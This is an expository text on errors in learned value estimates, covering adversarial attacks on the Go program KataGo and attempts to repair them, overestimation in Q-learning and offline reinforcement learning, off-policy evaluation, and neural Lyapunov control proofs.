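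To choose each new position to evaluate, the search walks down its tree from the current position, at each step following the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α P(c) √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

- V(c) is the average value estimate over the positions searched after move c, for the player about to move.
- P(c) is the probability the policy head gives the move.
- N is the number of positions in the tree from the current one down, including the current one.
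- n(c) is the number of those positions that come after move c, including the position c leads to.
- α sets how much weight the search gives to moves it has explored little.

Suppose α is 1, the values are chances of winning, and the tree holds 101 positions. A move the search has not tried starts with a value slightly below the current average, here 0.50.

| Move | Average value | Policy probability | Positions searched | Bonus | Total |
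|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.700 | 80 | 0.086 | 0.686 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.200 | 20 | 0.095 | 0.645 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.510 |

The search follows A. If the average values stay the same, it will not try C until the tree holds about 11,000 positions. KataGo normally plays the move with the most positions below it, so it is unlikely to play C before then, even if C is the only move that saves the game.

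An error in the policy head can delay the discovery of a good move, and an error in the value head can make the search misjudge the positions it reaches. Looking further ahead corrects a misjudged group if the search reaches positions in which the opponent has captured it, because the network then evaluates a board without those stones. If the capture is too many moves away, most of the estimates that the search averages are wrong.

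Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human when it searches more than about 128 positions per move.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat one opponent by finding its errors. Wang and colleagues trained one in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. Its search used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

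The adversary's network was small and started with random weights, so it would have lost every early game against the full program. Wang and colleagues first trained it against weak versions of KataGo from early in KataGo's own training, and moved to stronger versions as the adversary started to win. They then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

Their first adversary exploited the end of the game. Under the rules used, the players do not agree to remove hopeless stones before scoring. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones across KataGo's much larger area, which stopped that area from counting as KataGo's. KataGo could have captured these stones but passed instead. The adversary also passed, and won on points. After training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

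Wang and colleagues had switched off the features meant for play under human scoring, and KataGo had trained on the rules it was losing under, so it was probably not passing out of politeness, as a human might in a game that was already decided. After KataGo's last move in 250 of these games, its value head always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning, but it won only three of them.

The researchers repaired this by stopping KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The repair also created a new weakness, because in some positions whichever side moves first in an area loses its stones there, so the right choice is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up such positions.

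Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary from scratch against the repaired program. Its training took 14% as much compute as KataGo's and under 2% as many games.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two results are against the repaired program, and the last two are against the original. At 4,096 positions, the adversary also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original, so the repair did not cause the defeats. The 72% figure is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 84%. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move, even on expensive consumer hardware.

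### The ring of stones

The adversary first leaves a small, apparently lost group, which KataGo surrounds with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's value head rates the ring as safe while its liberties run out, and the program plays elsewhere until the adversary can capture the whole ring.

The diagram shows the last stage in miniature. X is KataGo, O is the adversary, and the star marks an empty point.

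```
 .  O  O  O  O  O  .
 O  X  X  X  X  X  O
 O  X  O  O  *  X  O
 O  X  X  X  X  X  O
 .  O  O  O  O  O  .
```

The ring has one liberty left, at the star. If O plays there, all twelve X stones come off the board. If X moves first, it can play there, capture the two stones inside and gain a liberty. In real games the rings are larger, and KataGo usually has many earlier chances to save them. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary began the encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could still have escaped until move 189. They thought even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the moves that would save the ring.

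Wu suggested that the network misjudges rings because it counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a closed ring, the information comes back to where it started, and the network may fail to detect this and count the same liberties again. The ring would then appear to have far more liberties than it does.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the idea that the closed shape matters. In a position from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone, which opened the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The largest differences inside the network appeared in a few groups of units in a late layer, and training on ring positions later changed the same units. These results connect the error to the ring but do not establish that the network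 is double-counting liberties.

The pair of boards works like the consistency tests that Fluri and colleagues ran on chess positions. It could have exposed the error without an adversary, but only if a tester had thought to compare closed rings with open ones. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness until their adversary found it.

In games it went on to lose, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture, though in some games it swung back and forth first. An operator who relied on it to decide when to step in would have done so too late. AlphaGo's estimate in game 4 had also fallen several moves too late, but from about 70%.

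### Other programs, people and non-transitivity

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played other programs. Even so, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both of which play better than any human. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People could transfer the method more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a large enough advantage that a human professional would be expected to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other players have since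 used the strategy against several more programs.

The adversary itself plays badly. A team member who was a beginner at Go beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked at about the level of a novice. It may have lost some games against humans because its search still modelled KataGo instead of them. The researchers doubted that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the adversary's methods often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

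The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human beginners, and human beginners beat the adversary. These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Rating systems give each player one number and predict that the player with the higher number will usually win, so no three ratings can predict all three results. KataGo's defeats are a large exception to a pattern that Czarnecki and colleagues argued for in 2020, in which games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger. That pattern would make a high rating good evidence of general soundness.

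The defeats also give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. A rating based on games against other strong programs gives no such bound, because those programs never try to build rings.

### What more search can repair

Wang and colleagues selected ten positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching 1,600 positions per move. Each was KataGo's last chance to win the game. They then let KataGo search more positions per move and checked whether its top choice became a winning move.

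| Positions searched | Winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

These positions came from games against an earlier adversary that had trained only against KataGo using little search. The final adversary had trained against KataGo searching up to 131,072 positions, and it set traps that took more moves to close. In 25 wins over KataGo at 10 million positions per move, an average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself, compared with 6.4 in 25 games with less search. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost while searching one million positions per move, and let it search a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

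Search therefore corrected many of the mistakes KataGo made against an attacker that had not prepared for search. It also reduced KataGo's losses against the stronger attacker, but that attacker could adapt by setting up captures that lay more moves ahead. The 72% win rate may underestimate what an adversary could achieve against KataGo at 10 million positions, because this adversary had never trained against that much search.

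Search also partly protected programs from attackers in other experiments. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Timbers and colleagues, whose attacker won 90% of Go games against a copy of AlphaZero without search and 65% when the copy searched 800 positions. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) describes tests of programs that play a card game with hidden hands. An attacker trained against the champion program, which does not search, won about 90% of games. Attackers trained the same way against two versions of Rubin's searching program won 62% and 69%.

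Rubin's comparison does not isolate the effect of search, because the searching program used a different network and knew the opponent's list of cards. The attacker won more often against the version that considered more possible hands, even though that version was stronger in ordinary play against the champion.

### Three attempts at a repair

Adversarial training means adding an attacker's games or positions to a program's training. KataGo's developers began doing this in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. Wu picked many of these positions by hand. The original adversary had been winning nearly every game, but by May 2023 it won none of 400 against the new network with 1,600 positions searched per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096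 positions searched per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. They trained new adversaries against each repaired program, because the old adversary's failure shows only that the program can resist an attack it has already trained on.

The seeded positions did not protect KataGo's December 2023 network from a new ring attack, which won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Another adversary found a different error, in which KataGo needlessly gave up two stones in a situation where it would have to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions then made the recapture illegal, so a group that the adversary had lost survived. This "gift" attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but far fewer when it searched more.

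KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024. By May, the ring adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games. Tseng and colleagues then trained an existing ring adversary further, using 293 GPU-days, under 1% of the compute that had gone into the new KataGo network. The resulting adversary won 75% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 56% when it searched 65,536.

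For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between defence and attack for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained on self-play games mixed with games against the latest adversary, which made up 18% of the total. A new adversary then trained against the updated KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it had trained against, although it rarely reached a 100% win rate. The ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 42% when it searched 65,536.

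Two other adversaries, not used in the nine rounds, won 81% and 91% of games when the repaired program searched 512 positions, but only 4% and 5% when it searched 4,096. The repair and a moderate amount of search worked well together against these two, but the ninth adversary's results show it would be a mistake to conclude that more search had made the program safe.

The nine rounds also reduced ordinary playing strength. When each searched 4,096 positions, the unrepaired KataGo network beat the repaired one in 66% of games. Finding the attacks took about 18 times as much compute as training the network against them.

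The third repair changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points in each layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local method that fails on large ones. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based program from scratch by self-play, and estimated that it matched the top human players when searching 32,768 positions per move. It won two of three games against professionals. A ring adversary trained further against it won 78% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. Even the original adversary, which had not trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the program searched 512.

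| Repaired program | Positions searched | Won by new adversary | Adversary's training compute as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, two separate adversaries | 512 | 81% and 91% | 5% and 9% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

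The last column includes the training of any earlier adversary from which the new one started. The percentage in the transformer's row is large because the transformer had received little training compared with KataGo. Adapting the original adversary to attack the transformer took less compute than training the transformer.

None of these programs was secure, but the repairs made attacks harder. Wang and colleagues found that reaching a given win rate took much more compute against a repaired network than against the original. They thought it plausible that, with far more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo could eventually take too much compute to be practical. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger and stronger networks that the KataGo project released from May 2024 onwards, so the 56% does not measure the current version's failure rate.

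### Why researchers suspect self-play

The ring weakness appears in several programs from different developers, and the transformer experiment makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely candidate, because all these programs learned through it.

In self-play, both sides use the same network. If it rates a ring of stones as safe, the ring's owner is unlikely to defend it and the opponent is unlikely to attack it. The ring then usually survives, so the result seems to confirm the estimate. Only games in which an opponent attacks the ring can contradict that estimate. Go has no dice to vary its games as backgammon does, and although KataGo's developers add randomness to its training games, this was evidently not enough for the network to learn about rings.

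In theory, some idealised forms of self-play reach a strategy that nobody can exploit. They require each player to find a best reply to the full history of its opponent's play. KataGo's training only adjusts a network towards the results of a limited search, so this guarantee does not cover it.

The evidence against self-play is still circumstantial. Neither team ran a direct test, which would train two programs with the same network and compute, one by ordinary self-play and one against a varied population of opponents, and then attack both equally hard. Methods that use varied opponents, or that aim directly for an unexploitable strategy, have worked in StarCraft II and Stratego, but this does not show that they would remove the ring error from a Go program as strong as KataGo.

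Some results also suggest that a lack of examples is not the whole explanation. During the nine rounds, the program played many games against ring attacks, yet variations that looked minor to human players still beat it. Perhaps these networks have trouble learning the general idea of a closed ring, as small networks had trouble learning parity in Nim. Or the examples may have come too late, after years of self-play had established a different way of judging groups. Tseng and colleagues left open whether the cause is this style of training or deep learning more generally, and did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error.

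### Whether rare positions matter

Much of the evidence suggests that these rings hardly ever occur in normal games. One could therefore argue that the defeats are weak evidence of how well KataGo plays. Wu and the researchers agree that the positions are very uncommon. Players and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited the weakness. The researchers also tried simple attacks, such as playing at random around the edge or mirroring KataGo's moves. These almost never beat the repaired program, which suggests that opponents are unlikely to find a winning method by accident.

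How often rings form depends on who is playing. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the adversary lost and found that a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, had formed in every one. KataGo's general strength did not prevent this, because surrounding the bait is often reasonable play. The losing mistake comes later, when KataGo fails to defend.

Suppose the error decides one ordinary game in 100,000. A test match of 1,000 ordinary games would have only a 1% chance of revealing it. Now suppose the program plays 1,000 games on a public server, where one opponent in a hundred knows how to exploit the error and wins 90% of the time. The error would cause an average of nine losses, about 900 times as many as in 1,000 ordinary games.

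The reply is therefore mostly sound for a player who uses KataGo to review an ordinary game, although Wang and colleagues report no measurement of how often rings occur in human play. It does not help someone who offers the program as an opponent to strangers. Publishing the attack also changed which positions would arise in those games, because players could now learn it from game records. Some players found and reported new kinds of ring, and KataGo's developers added these positions to the training as well.

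## Atari and recorded data: value estimates that exceed the returns

Researchers found KataGo's errors by training an opponent to look for them. In Q-learning, a common method for training programs to act, estimates can be badly wrong even without an opponent. The method repeatedly takes the highest of several estimates, so errors that raise a value are more likely to spread than errors that lower one. On Atari video games, researchers could measure this overestimation by playing the games and comparing the rewards with the predictions, but they can't do that when they have only a record of another system's actions.

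### Q-learning and its target

Q-learning estimates action-values. The action-value Q(s, a) is the total future reward a program can expect if it takes action a in state s and the best available actions after that. Suppose the action earns a reward r and leads to state s′. The program then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

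The target uses bootstrapping, and its maximum introduces the selection effect. An overestimate at s′ therefore tends to raise the estimate for s, which in turn raises the estimates for the states that lead to s.

Suppose a program passes through states 1, 2 and 3 and then stops. Each state offers three actions, which all lead to the next state, and no action earns a reward, so every true value is zero. The program's network cannot match its targets exactly. In each state, its estimate is 0.1 too high for one action, correct for another and 0.1 too low for the third, so its errors average zero. With γ = 1, learning works backwards from state 3 as follows.

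| State | Target | Estimates for the three actions | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 |

If state 3 led back to state 1 instead of ending the run, every lap would add another 0.3 to the targets. With a discount factor of 0.99, the targets would still grow to 9.9.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) first analyzed this overestimation in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that n actions are equally good and that the errors in their estimated values are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. Each update then overestimates by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions, that is two thirds of ε before discounting. The effect shrinks when one action is clearly better than the rest, because errors are then less likely to change which action has the highest estimate.

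An overestimate does no harm if it raises every value equally. But discounting leaves only small differences between neighbouring states, which uneven errors can easily reverse. Suppose reaching a goal earns 1 and γ is 0.98. The last action before the goal is worth 1, and the action before that is worth 0.98. If the maximum is 0.03 too high, the earlier action is valued at 0.98 × 1.03 = 1.009, and the program rates the state further from the goal above the nearer one. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that learning a 60-step path with five actions per state would require an ε below about 0.0094.

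Thrun and Schwartz tested the theory on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Their best learner failed completely once the discount factor γ reached 0.98. One of the less successful networks often produced values that exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the total reward in a run could not exceed 1. They suggested using TD(λ) with λ above zero, as TD-Gammon did, because its updates include more of the rewards actually received.

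### Predicted and actual returns on Atari

DeepMind introduced the best-known version of DQN in 2015. DQN combines Q-learning with a deep neural network, which takes the last four frames of an Atari game and estimates the value of each joystick action. It stores its experience and trains on random samples from it. It calculates the training targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, and replaces that copy only every 10,000 steps to keep the targets steady.

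Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, considered Atari close to a best case for Q-learning because the network was flexible and the games had no random events. At regular intervals in training, they averaged the network's highest action-value at each step over 125,000 steps of play. After training, they ran the best policy and averaged the discounted rewards that followed each state it visited. If the network's estimates were unbiased, their average should have matched these returns by the end of training.

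DQN's final predictions were too high in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, they grew so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and DQN's scores fell as its predictions rose. In Pong, the predictions were slightly too high, but the play was still optimal.

Double DQN reduces overestimation by using one network to choose an action and another to score it. Suppose two actions in the next state are both worth 4, but the first network scores them at 5 and 4. It chooses the action it overestimates, but the second network may score that action closer to 4.

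| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Main network's estimate | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Target network's estimate | 4.2 | 5.0 |

DQN uses the target network's highest estimate, 5.0. Double DQN chooses A, the action the main network rates highest, and uses the target network's estimate for it, 4.2. An error raises the target only if both networks make it. Van Hasselt introduced the idea in *Double Q-learning* and showed that such estimates are sometimes too low.

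The scores below are percentages on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 100.

| | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 49 games | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Asterix | 70% | 180% |
| Wizard of Wor | 67% | 111% |
| Road Runner | 233% | 617% |
| Atlantis | 452% | 321% |
| Centipede | 63% | 21% |

Double DQN changed only the learning target and kept settings that DeepMind had tuned for DQN. Learning became much more stable in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, which is good evidence that the overestimates had caused the falling scores in those games. Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games, lower in 18 and the same in one.

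A program might also do well by memorising a sequence of actions from the usual starting point. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore ran further tests that started from 100 moments in a human expert's play. DQN's median score was 47.5% and Double DQN's was 88.4%. These tests allowed up to 30 minutes of play instead of five, so the new starting points may not fully explain why DQN scored lower than in the earlier tests.

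Double DQN did not eliminate overestimation. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, point out that the target network is a delayed copy of the main one, so the two share many errors. They trained two sets of action-values on different samples of experience and used each set to score the actions the other chose. Averaged over five runs per game, their method overestimated less than Double DQN and beat it in 47 of 57 games.

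### Why the maximum favours unrecorded actions

During training on Atari, van Hasselt and colleagues tested each program every million steps and kept the best version. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards, with no new trials. Developers use this method when trials are expensive or dangerous, so they can't measure the returns or test versions to choose the best one.

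The program's errors also depend on how well the record covers each action. The data keep an action's estimate close to its true value if the action appears often in a given state, but the estimate for an action that never appears there depends on how the network extrapolates from other examples. Suppose the record covers one action thoroughly, and the network has learned its true value, 1. Nine other actions are absent from the record and are worth 0, but the network's estimates for them have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. At least one of the nine estimates will exceed 1 in 79% of such states. The program will then choose an untried action, and Q-learning will carry its inflated value into the estimates for earlier states.

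In ordinary Q-learning, this mistake can correct itself, because the program tries the overrated action, receives a poor reward and lowers the estimate. In offline training, the program never tries the action, so the estimate can stay wrong no matter how long it trains.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this extrapolation error. They demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a relative of DQN for actions that vary continuously. One agent controlled the robot and recorded its experience. A second agent learned only from the record. The researchers used three kinds of record:

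- all the experience of an agent that trained for a million steps with large random variations in its actions;
- the experience of an agent that was still learning, which both agents trained on at the same time;
- a million steps by an agent that had already learned the task.

In all three experiments, the second agent did much worse than the agent whose data it used. This is most surprising when the two learned together, because they used the same algorithm and data. Only the first agent could act on its own estimates and see the results, and its values stayed stable while the second agent's diverged. When the second agent had only an expert's record, it soon preferred actions the expert had not taken, and it failed to learn the task.

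The problem also occurred outside robotics. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that the existing offline methods it tested on Atari did worse than the policy that generated the data.

### Staying near the recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed restricting the program to actions similar to those in the recorded data. Their method, BCQ, trains a network to generate actions that the recording agent could plausibly have taken in a given state. BCQ generates several of these actions, adjusts each slightly and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. For a similar reason, developers of language models limit how far training can move a model from its starting point.

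How far BCQ can depart from the recorded behavior depends on how many actions it generates and how much it can adjust them. If it generates one action and makes no adjustment, it imitates the recording agent. As the number of actions and the size of the adjustments increase, it approaches ordinary Q-learning and is again exposed to extrapolation error. BCQ matched or beat the recording agent in the three Hopper experiments and in another with a noisy expert.

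Because BCQ is restricted to actions like those in the record, it cannot find a good action that is unlike any of them. The restriction also depends on how well the generating network predicts what the recording agent would do. When the record came from an expert, plain imitation did better than BCQ.

### Conservative estimates

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the choice of actions free and lowered the estimates instead. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual training error:

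α × (average value of the actions the policy prefers − average value of the recorded actions).

Training to reduce this penalty lowers the values of actions the policy takes more often than the recording agent did, and raises the values of actions it takes less often. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. For a table of values, the adjustment to each action is

−α (π/b − 1),

where π is the probability that the new policy takes the action and b is its frequency in the record.

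Suppose that in some state, action A makes up 90% of the recorded actions and is worth 1.0, while action B makes up 10% and is worth 1.5. With α = 0.1, a policy that always takes B has an estimated value of 1.5 − 0.1 × (1/0.1 − 1) = 0.6, and one that always takes A has an estimated value of 0.99. CQL therefore ranks always taking A above always taking B, although B is worth more. The policy with the highest penalised value takes B about a third of the time. With α = 0.01, CQL would always choose B, but would give less protection if the estimate for B were wrong.

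Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. The proof covers values stored in tables and some simple networks, but not deep networks in general, so they checked the result on Hopper by running the learned policies. The table gives the predicted value minus the measured return for three records. For comparison, it includes the common precaution of training several networks and using the lowest estimate.

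| Record | CQL | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert play | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| Mixed play | −11 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Medium play | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

Using more networks reduced the error, but it remained enormous. Networks trained on the same record can all extrapolate to too high a value for the same action missing from that record, so even their lowest estimate may be far too high.

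A low estimate is safer than an inflated one, but it does not make a policy good, since a function that valued every action at minus one trillion would also be a lower bound. CQL's policies did very well on some recorded data that mixed random and expert play, scoring 92.5 on one such task where imitation scored 1.3. On the same robot with expert data only, imitation scored slightly higher than CQL, 107.0 against 104.8. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later found that CQL's performance fell as the share of random data increased.

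Kumar and colleagues also did not resolve when to stop training. In supervised learning, a developer stops when the error on held-out examples begins to rise, but offline reinforcement learning had no equally simple test.

### Estimating a policy's return from old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would do from data that another policy collected. A simple approach is to give more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce. This is called importance weighting. The weight of a run is the product, over all its steps, of

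(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the recording policy).

The estimate is the average, over the recorded runs, of each run's return multiplied by its weight. Suppose going left earns 1 and going right earns 0. The recording policy goes left half the time, and the new policy goes left 90% of the time. Each recorded left turn has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and half the runs go left, so the estimate averages 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 = 0.9, which is the new policy's true average return.

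Multiplying the ratios over many steps causes the difficulty. The weights always average 1, but a few become huge while most shrink towards zero. In the left-right example, if p is the probability that the new policy goes left, the average squared weight after T steps is [2p² + 2(1 − p)²]^T, and the variance of the weights is this number minus 1.

| Probability of left under new policy | Average squared weight, 10 steps | 100 steps |
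|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 million |
| 0.9 | 141 | 3 × 10^21 |
| 1.0 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The effective number of runs is the number of recorded runs divided by the average squared weight. It is roughly how many runs of the new policy itself would be equally informative. For a million recorded runs of 100 steps, the effective number is about 20,000 when p is 0.6 and less than one when p is 0.7.

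The data may not reveal this problem. If the new policy always goes left, any recorded run that includes a right turn has a weight of zero. In a million recorded runs of 100 steps, every run would almost certainly include at least one. The estimate and its sample variance would then both be exactly zero, whatever the policy's true value, and the estimate would look perfectly precise.

Importance weighting also requires the recording policy's action probabilities, which Fujimoto and colleagues note may be unavailable. Other methods weight individual states instead of whole runs. Kumar and colleagues report that this usually reduces variance but adds bias, and that actions missing from the data can again make the estimates less accurate. A developer can also train action-values for the new policy and read its expected return from them, but these values need checking too.

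### Choosing between policies in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has improved the methods for checking estimates from recorded data, but trials are still needed. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, found that a program could learn even a changed version of the task from old data. It was harder to identify the best policy, or when to stop training, without trying the policies out.

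*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) studies how to choose between several learned estimates of one policy's action-values. Held-out data cannot be used to score the estimates directly, because the data come from a different policy and do not contain the returns that the evaluated policy would have earned. Choosing the estimate with the smallest squared difference between each prediction and its one-step target, a method that resembles Samuel's use of delta, can reject the correct estimate.

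Suppose a coin toss leads from a start state to either a good state, where the reward is 1, or a bad state, where the reward is −1. The run then ends.

| Candidate | Start | Good state | Bad state | Squared error at first step | At second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong values | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The correct candidate has the larger error because no prediction made before the toss can match its outcome. The wrong candidate understates the difference between the two outcomes, so the toss adds less to its error.

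The method of van der Laan and colleagues multiplies the one-step error by the difference between two candidates' values, instead of squaring it, and averages the result over the held-out data. In the example, the candidates agree at the start, so the coin toss contributes nothing. In the good and bad states, the product is 0 for the correct candidate and 0.25 for the wrong one. With many candidates, the method compares each with all the others, subtracts a penalty for large differences and chooses the candidate whose worst result is smallest.

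The new method was tested on 220 combinations of simulated robots, recorded data and policies, with 60 candidates for each combination. With this method, the average error in a policy's estimated value was about 60% of the range between the best and worst policies. An earlier tournament method did about equally well, and squared one-step error gave 73%. On a separate set of Hopper tests, the new method did better than both.

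Estimates with errors of 60% of the range are a weak basis for choosing a policy. Some of the error may be shared by all the policies and cancel when they are compared, as it did for TD-Gammon's moves, but these averages do not measure how often the ranking is right. Better selection may not fix the problem, because the method's guarantees are relative to the best available candidate, and all 60 may be poor.

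Van der Laan and colleagues also tested a version with importance weights. To limit the variance, they capped the weights at 50 and discarded candidate weightings whose effective number of runs was below 5% of the total. This version did better on average when about a tenth of the recorded runs came from the policy being evaluated. On other data, its advantage was inconsistent, and more accurate weights did not always give more accurate values.

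A developer who has an estimate for each policy still faces the selection effect. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) distinguishes greedy selection, which takes the highest estimate, from pessimistic selection, which first subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If one policy has an estimate of 10 and a penalty of 4, and another has 8 and a penalty of 1, pessimistic selection picks the second. This helps only if the penalty reflects the real uncertainty, and a penalty based on the sample variance would have been zero for the policy that always went left.

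Other researchers combine recorded data with a small number of trials. Bozkurt (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, considers it risky to deploy a policy based on off-policy estimates alone. His method uses them only as a starting point, then tries and further trains the policies that look most promising, allowing for the uncertainty in each estimate. According to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trials spent comparing policies make it easier to find the best one but leave fewer trials for improving it.

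## Control systems: proofs that cover every state in a region

A proof can sometimes replace trials when a developer has equations for how a system moves, not just recorded data. Control engineers have long used such proofs for machines that must return to a steady state, and some now apply them to scores learned by neural networks.

### A score that must fall along every path

An inverted pendulum is a rod with a weight on top and a motor at its base. Its state consists of θ, the angle from upright, and ω, the rate at which θ is changing. The controller uses these two numbers to set the motor's force and is meant to bring both to zero.

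A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number and meets three conditions in some region around the target:

- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive at every other state.
- V is falling at every other state, given how the controlled system moves from there.

When the rod is near upright, gravity accelerates it away from upright at a rate of θ, in convenient units. Suppose the controller adds −2θ − ω, so the total acceleration is −θ − ω. Calculus then gives the rate of change of any proposed score.

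| Proposed score | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| θ² + ω² | −2ω² |
| 1.5θ² + θω + ω² | −(θ² + ω²) |

The first score breaks the third condition because it stops falling whenever the rod is leaning but momentarily still. The second meets all three conditions, but it is valid only near upright because gravity's true effect depends on the sine of the angle. Wider swings may need a more complicated function.

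If the conditions hold, a system that starts close enough to the target stays near it and converges to it. To find a safe set of starting states, the engineer chooses a number c such that all states with V below c lie inside the region. The system cannot leave this set, because V would have to rise to c first. The set is a proven part of the region of attraction, which contains all the states from which the system returns to its target.

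A Lyapunov function resembles a value function, but it only has to satisfy inequalities, not match a specific quantity, so many functions qualify. Suppose the pendulum incurs a penalty of θ² + ω² per unit of time. The second score falls at exactly that rate and ends at zero, so it equals the total future penalty. Doubling the score would make it wrong as a prediction, but it would still be a Lyapunov function. Unlike Samuel's delta, the Lyapunov check rejects a constant score, because it never falls.

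### Training against a solver

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) used a loop to train a network as the Lyapunov function and adjust the controller at the same time.

1. Start with a standard controller designed for small movements, a random network and a sample of states.
2. Adjust the controller and the network to reduce the average violation over the sample, which is the mean of max(0, −V) + max(0, rate of change of V), plus V² at the target.
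3. Have a solver search the whole region for a state that breaks a condition.
4. If it finds one, add that state to the sample and return to step 2. If it proves that there are none, stop.

Unlike KataGo's adversarial training, this loop ends only when the solver, dReal, proves that the region contains no violations. dReal may report a violation where there is only a near miss, but it never reports that a region is clear when it contains a real violation. A false report leads to some extra training and does not affect the final guarantee.

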